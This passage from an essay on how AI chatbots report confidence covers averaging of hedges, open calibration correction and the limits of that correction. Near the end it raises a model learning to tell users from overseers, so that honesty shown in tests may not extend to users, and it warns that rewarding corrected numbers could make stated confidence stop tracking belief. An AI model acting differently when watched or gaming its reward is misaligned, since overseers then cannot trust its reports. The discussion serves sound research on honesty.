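Users may not keep the numbers apart, though. Duan and colleagues cite psychological work in which listeners who heard several probability words in one statement tended to average them. If the traveller did this with 90% and 60%, she would get 75% and still take the bus, but someone with a threshold of 70% would wrongly rely on the answer. *Truthful AI* raises a related concern that evaluators might judge statements such as "I think" as reports about the system while users take them as claims about the world. Even two clearly labelled numbers leave out why the chatbot is unsure. Yona and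 colleagues point out that "It depends on what you meant" and "I do not recall" call for different responses from the user.

Another way is to have the model report its own confidence and let separate software correct the number in the open. The correction replaces each stated confidence *s* with

$$f(s) = \text{share right among past answers stated with confidence } s$$

For the traveller's chatbot, *f*(0.9) = 0.6. She sees 60%, and the auditor sees both the original 90% and the correction. The company can be held accountable for the 60%, which is its claim about its product's record, while the 90% remains the model's report.

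Such corrections can work well on familiar questions. Duan and colleagues applied one to confidence scores for GPT-4o's hedging phrases on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical questions, and average calibration error fell from 0.131 to 0.028. They had already fitted the phrase scores to GPT-4o's record of right answers, so the result shows that correction can improve calibration but doesn't show that the original wording was honest.

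If a higher report always gets a higher corrected number, the ranking of the answers doesn't change, so correction can't make the numbers better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If a chatbot reports 90% for every answer, its users will see 60% for every answer. The correction also goes out of date when the developer updates the model, and it needs outcomes from similar questions. When there are no such outcomes, as with the invisible tampering in the vault, it is better to show the original number and say that nobody has been able to check it. A correction learned from trivia would make the number look more reliable than it is.

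Developers also have to keep the corrected number out of the model's training rewards, or the 90% may stop reflecting its credence.

The remaining option is to give each setting its own priority. A medical chatbot for the public would aim for calibrated numbers, and a model under test in a laboratory would report its own confidence. *Truthful AI* similarly expects standards to differ between domains such as legal information and television recommendations. Separate priorities work if the two settings use separate systems. When one model serves both, it has to learn to distinguish users from overseers, and an overseer then can't assume that the honesty she sees in tests extends to anyone else. Open correction avoids this problem because the model gives everyone the same report, so the overseer can test the reports that users' numbers come from.
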